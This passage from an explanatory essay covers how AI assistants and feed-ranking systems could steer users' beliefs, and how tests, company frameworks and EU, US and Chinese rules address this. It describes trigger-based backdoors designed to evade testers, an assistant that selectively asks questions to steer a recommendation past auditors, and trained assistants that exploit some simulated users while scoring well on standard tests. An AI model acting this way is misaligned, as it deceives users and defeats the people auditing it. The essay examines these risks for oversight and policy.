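An assistant can be disloyal in the questions it asks as well as the answers it gives. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines this with a simulated shopping agent. Suppose the teacher asks an assistant which council candidate to support. The assistant asks about parking, on which the teacher agrees with the candidate it favours, but not about air quality, on which they disagree. Its recommendation follows from the teacher's answers, so an auditor who checked only that step would find nothing wrong.

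AI assistants' loyalty to their users is already under some commercial pressure. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) found that several assistants had begun carrying advertising by May 2026, generally in clearly labelled units. Labelling an advertisement doesn't prove that the rest of the answer is impartial.

Checking loyalty properly would take several kinds of evidence. Kapoor and colleagues propose the first two in this list, and Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend the others for protecting AI systems against secret tampering:

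- Open models that users or small firms can run on their own hardware or a private cloud, so that a platform company cannot quietly change them.
- Credentials that state which model an agent uses, who answers for its actions and whether it has a duty to act for its user.
- Auditable records of what data went into the model and where the data came from.
- Tests of the model's behaviour, combined with inspection of its internal workings.
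- Monitoring for harmful behaviour while people are using it.

Banerjee and Aarne consider a general political slant the least worrying kind of tampering, because ordinary tests can detect it fairly easily. A backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, is harder to find. An attacker can require two triggers at once, including one that testers are unlikely to use. A slant shown only to undecided voters would be a political example of a backdoor. Kapoor and colleagues concede that guaranteeing an agent's loyalty is "far from solved", and that a company may start out building loyal agents and later change its mind.

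### Choosing one's own ranking

In 2020 a Stanford group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed "middleware", independent software that would rank a platform's posts in place of the platform's own algorithm. The courier could keep the same social network but have a newspaper, a drivers' association or a university rank the posts. Bluesky, a smaller social network, already lets users choose among feeds that anyone can build. Outsiders can also re-rank Facebook, Reddit and X without the companies' help, as Piccardi, Stray and their colleagues did with browser extensions, though only on computers.

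Middleware would weaken an owner's power to steer everyone at once, but only to the extent that people used it. About three-quarters of the people recruited for the X experiment were on the default feed. Suppose everybody used the default filter, and a slant in it raised the Yes vote for the road charge by 1.2 percentage points. If a quarter of them moved to independent filters with no overall leaning, the slant would still raise the Yes vote by 0.9 points.

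Fragmentation might get worse, because some people would choose a ranking that favors their side. That is a serious drawback if people's own choices already narrow what they see more than algorithms do. Middleware providers would also need access to what appears in a user's feed, including posts from friends who may never have agreed to that.

### Ranking by agreement across a divide

Cross-divide ranking, often called bridging, rewards approval from people who usually disagree, whereas engagement ranking rewards a post that one camp loves even if the other hates it. X uses bridging in Community Notes, where volunteers write corrections to misleading posts and rate each other's notes.

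Suppose 80 drivers and 20 non-drivers rate two notes under a post about the road charge.

| | Drivers who approve | Non-drivers who approve | Total approvals | Average of the two groups' rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A: "The council just wants drivers' money" | 72 (90%) | 2 (10%) | 74 | 50% |
| Note B: "The council's forecast is a cut in traffic of 2% to 20%" | 56 (70%) | 14 (70%) | 70 | 70% |

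A simple count puts note A first, while the average across groups puts note B first. X doesn't need to know who drives, because its software learns a taste number for each rater and each note, much as the film-rating system did for viewers and films. It then scores a note mainly by b(item), the approval that shared taste doesn't explain.

In a 2025 paper, Isaac Slaughter and colleagues estimated that a note cut later reposts of a misleading post by nearly half. But most sharing happens before a note appears, so reposts over a post's whole life fell by only about 12%. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, found in 2025 that more than 90% of notes never reached the public. These may include true notes that one camp dislikes.

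There is less evidence that bridging changes opinions. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the ranking that favoured posts of interest to both parties had no statistically significant effect on its own. Bridging mainly counters the drift towards hostility that ranking for engagement can cause. A platform's owner can still adjust the formula, and a mistake that both camps share would easily get through. Fake accounts could also pose as members of both camps to manufacture the agreement that the ranking rewards.

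### Testing models for manipulation and slant

A test for manipulation can measure how often a model uses manipulative techniques, or whether people change their beliefs and behaviour after talking to it. Google DeepMind researchers measured both in 2026, in experiments on public policy, finance and health with about 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. How often the model used manipulative techniques did not reliably predict how much it influenced people. Counting guilt trips and false urgency in transcripts is therefore a poor substitute for experiments on people, even though the experiments cost much more and take longer.

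Political slant is easier to test. In 2025 Anthropic published a method that gives a model matching requests from opposite sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it, and compares the depth and quality of the answers. This would probably catch a crude change like the one in Grok's instructions, but it would be unlikely to catch a morning digest that regularly left out the news most favorable to one side.

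Testers also need to simulate the kinds of users an assistant might exploit. The assistants that Williams and colleagues trained learned to exploit 2% of simulated users while scoring well on standard tests. A good test of a personal assistant would therefore include simulated users who differ in their politics and weaknesses and have months of stored conversations. Such tests can show that a model influences people or favors one side, but they don't stop its owner from releasing it.

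### What the companies have promised

The leading companies publish frameworks for handling the most severe risks from their models, and they disagree about whether persuasion belongs there.

| Company | Persuasion in its framework for severe risks | Other relevant rules |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tracked from 2023, removed in April 2025 | Limits on political campaigning; rules for how models should behave |
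| Google DeepMind | A danger threshold for "harmful manipulation" since September 2025 | Experiments on people, as described above |
| Anthropic | No threshold in its 2024 policy, which called persuasion too poorly understood to include | A constitution that tells Claude not to manipulate people; limits on political uses |

Google DeepMind's approach comes closest to addressing the manipulation of whole populations. Its threshold concerns models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings. But a slight slant in an assistant's answers could decide a close referendum if millions of people used it, even if the the change in any one user might never count as substantial. Critch and Russell's scope sensitivity, which calls for more caution as the number of copies grows, would address this problem better than a test of one model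 with one person.

OpenAI treats persuasion mainly as a matter of acceptable use. That makes sense for a campaign that breaks the rules, but it does little to protect people from the company's own mistakes, such as the sycophantic update. All three companies wrote these policies themselves and can rewrite them, as OpenAI did.

### European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has the most detailed rules on recommender systems. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must explain the main criteria behind their rankings and offer at least one option that doesn't use profiling. They must also assess and reduce risks to public debate and elections, pay for yearly independent audits, and give researchers access to data. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to make its unprofiled feeds easier to choose and to stop its apps from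 switching people back to profiled ones.

An unprofiled feed stops a platform from using pooled data to choose posts for a particular person. The evidence that this protects anyone's beliefs is weak, since attitudes did not measurably change when people in the Meta and X experiments stopped using the algorithmic feed.

The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, its first fine under the DSA. Goodwin's *EC Issues First Non-Compliance Fine Under The DSA* lists three violations: misleading "verified" badges, an inadequate advertising archive and barriers to researchers. The badges matter for steering because people could buy both prominence and the appearance of authenticity. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, notes that X ranked paying users' replies higher and spent an average of only 53 to 79 seconds reviewing each application.

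Alaphilippe (2026), in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X*, reports that the Commission relied partly on evidence from European civil society groups in that case. But the Commission did not publish its decision, and the public saw it only because the US House of Representatives released it. When Alaphilippe's organisation asked why, one reason the Commission gave was that publication could make companies less willing to cooperate. Withholding the decision makes it harder for other auditors to learn from the case.

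The Commission has since turned to the design of feeds. In February 2026 it preliminarily found TikTok's design addictive, including its "highly personalised recommender system" (IT-Online, 2026, *European Commission calls out TikTok's 'addictive' algorithm*). In July it reached a similar preliminary finding about Facebook and Instagram, which Meta disputes (Duffy, 2026, *Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive design' may violate European law, EU Commission finds*).

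On 6 November the Commission went further and objected to the algorithm behind TikTok's "For You" feed. The Straits Times' *EU tells TikTok to change ‘harmful’ For You feed* reports that the Commission suggested giving more weight to users' stated preferences and no longer using viewing time to choose videos. An EU official admitted that the target was TikTok's engagement-based business model. TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Boston 25 News' *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. The company can respond before the Commission decides on a fine of up to 6% of TikTok's yearly revenue.

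These feed cases concern compulsive use, mental health and body image, not political beliefs. But a feed that ignored viewing time would be less likely to learn that angry videos keep drivers watching. The remedy could therefore reduce accidental drift, though an owner could still add a political preference to the ranking.

The EU's AI Act deals with manipulation more directly. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. An assistant that lied to voters about who would have to pay the road charge might break this rule. An assistant that told only the truth but left out one side's best arguments would be much harder to prosecute, and each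 user's share of the harm would be tiny.

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 commits signatories that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code, and xAI signed the chapter containing this commitment, but Meta refused. OpenAI has therefore agreed in Europe to assess a risk that it dropped from its own framework. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the legal duties underlying the code.

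### American and Chinese rules

The United States has no comparable federal law. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that the Constitution generally protects a platform's choices about which posts to show, although it did not decide whether this covers algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour. A law requiring politically balanced feeds would therefore probably fail in court. Rules about disclosure or fraud have better prospects. Since 2019, for example, California has banned bots that pretend to be human to influence a vote. Texas has a narrower law against AI designed to push people into self-harm, violence or crime.

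The federal government has more freedom in choosing what it buys. A July 2025 presidential order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. This could discourage a slant like Grok's, but it also gives the government a say in what counts as neutral. That could affect the models the public uses too, because a company may not want to maintain a separate one for everyone else.

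China's rules let users switch personalisation off and forbid companies to use algorithms to manipulate lists of trending topics. In December 2025 its internet regulator proposed rules against emotional manipulation by humanlike chatbots, which would also have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. These measures restrict companies, but the same regulator requires filters to promote official values. A Chinese assistant could therefore pass every government test of loyalty to its users and still put the government's interests ahead of theirs.
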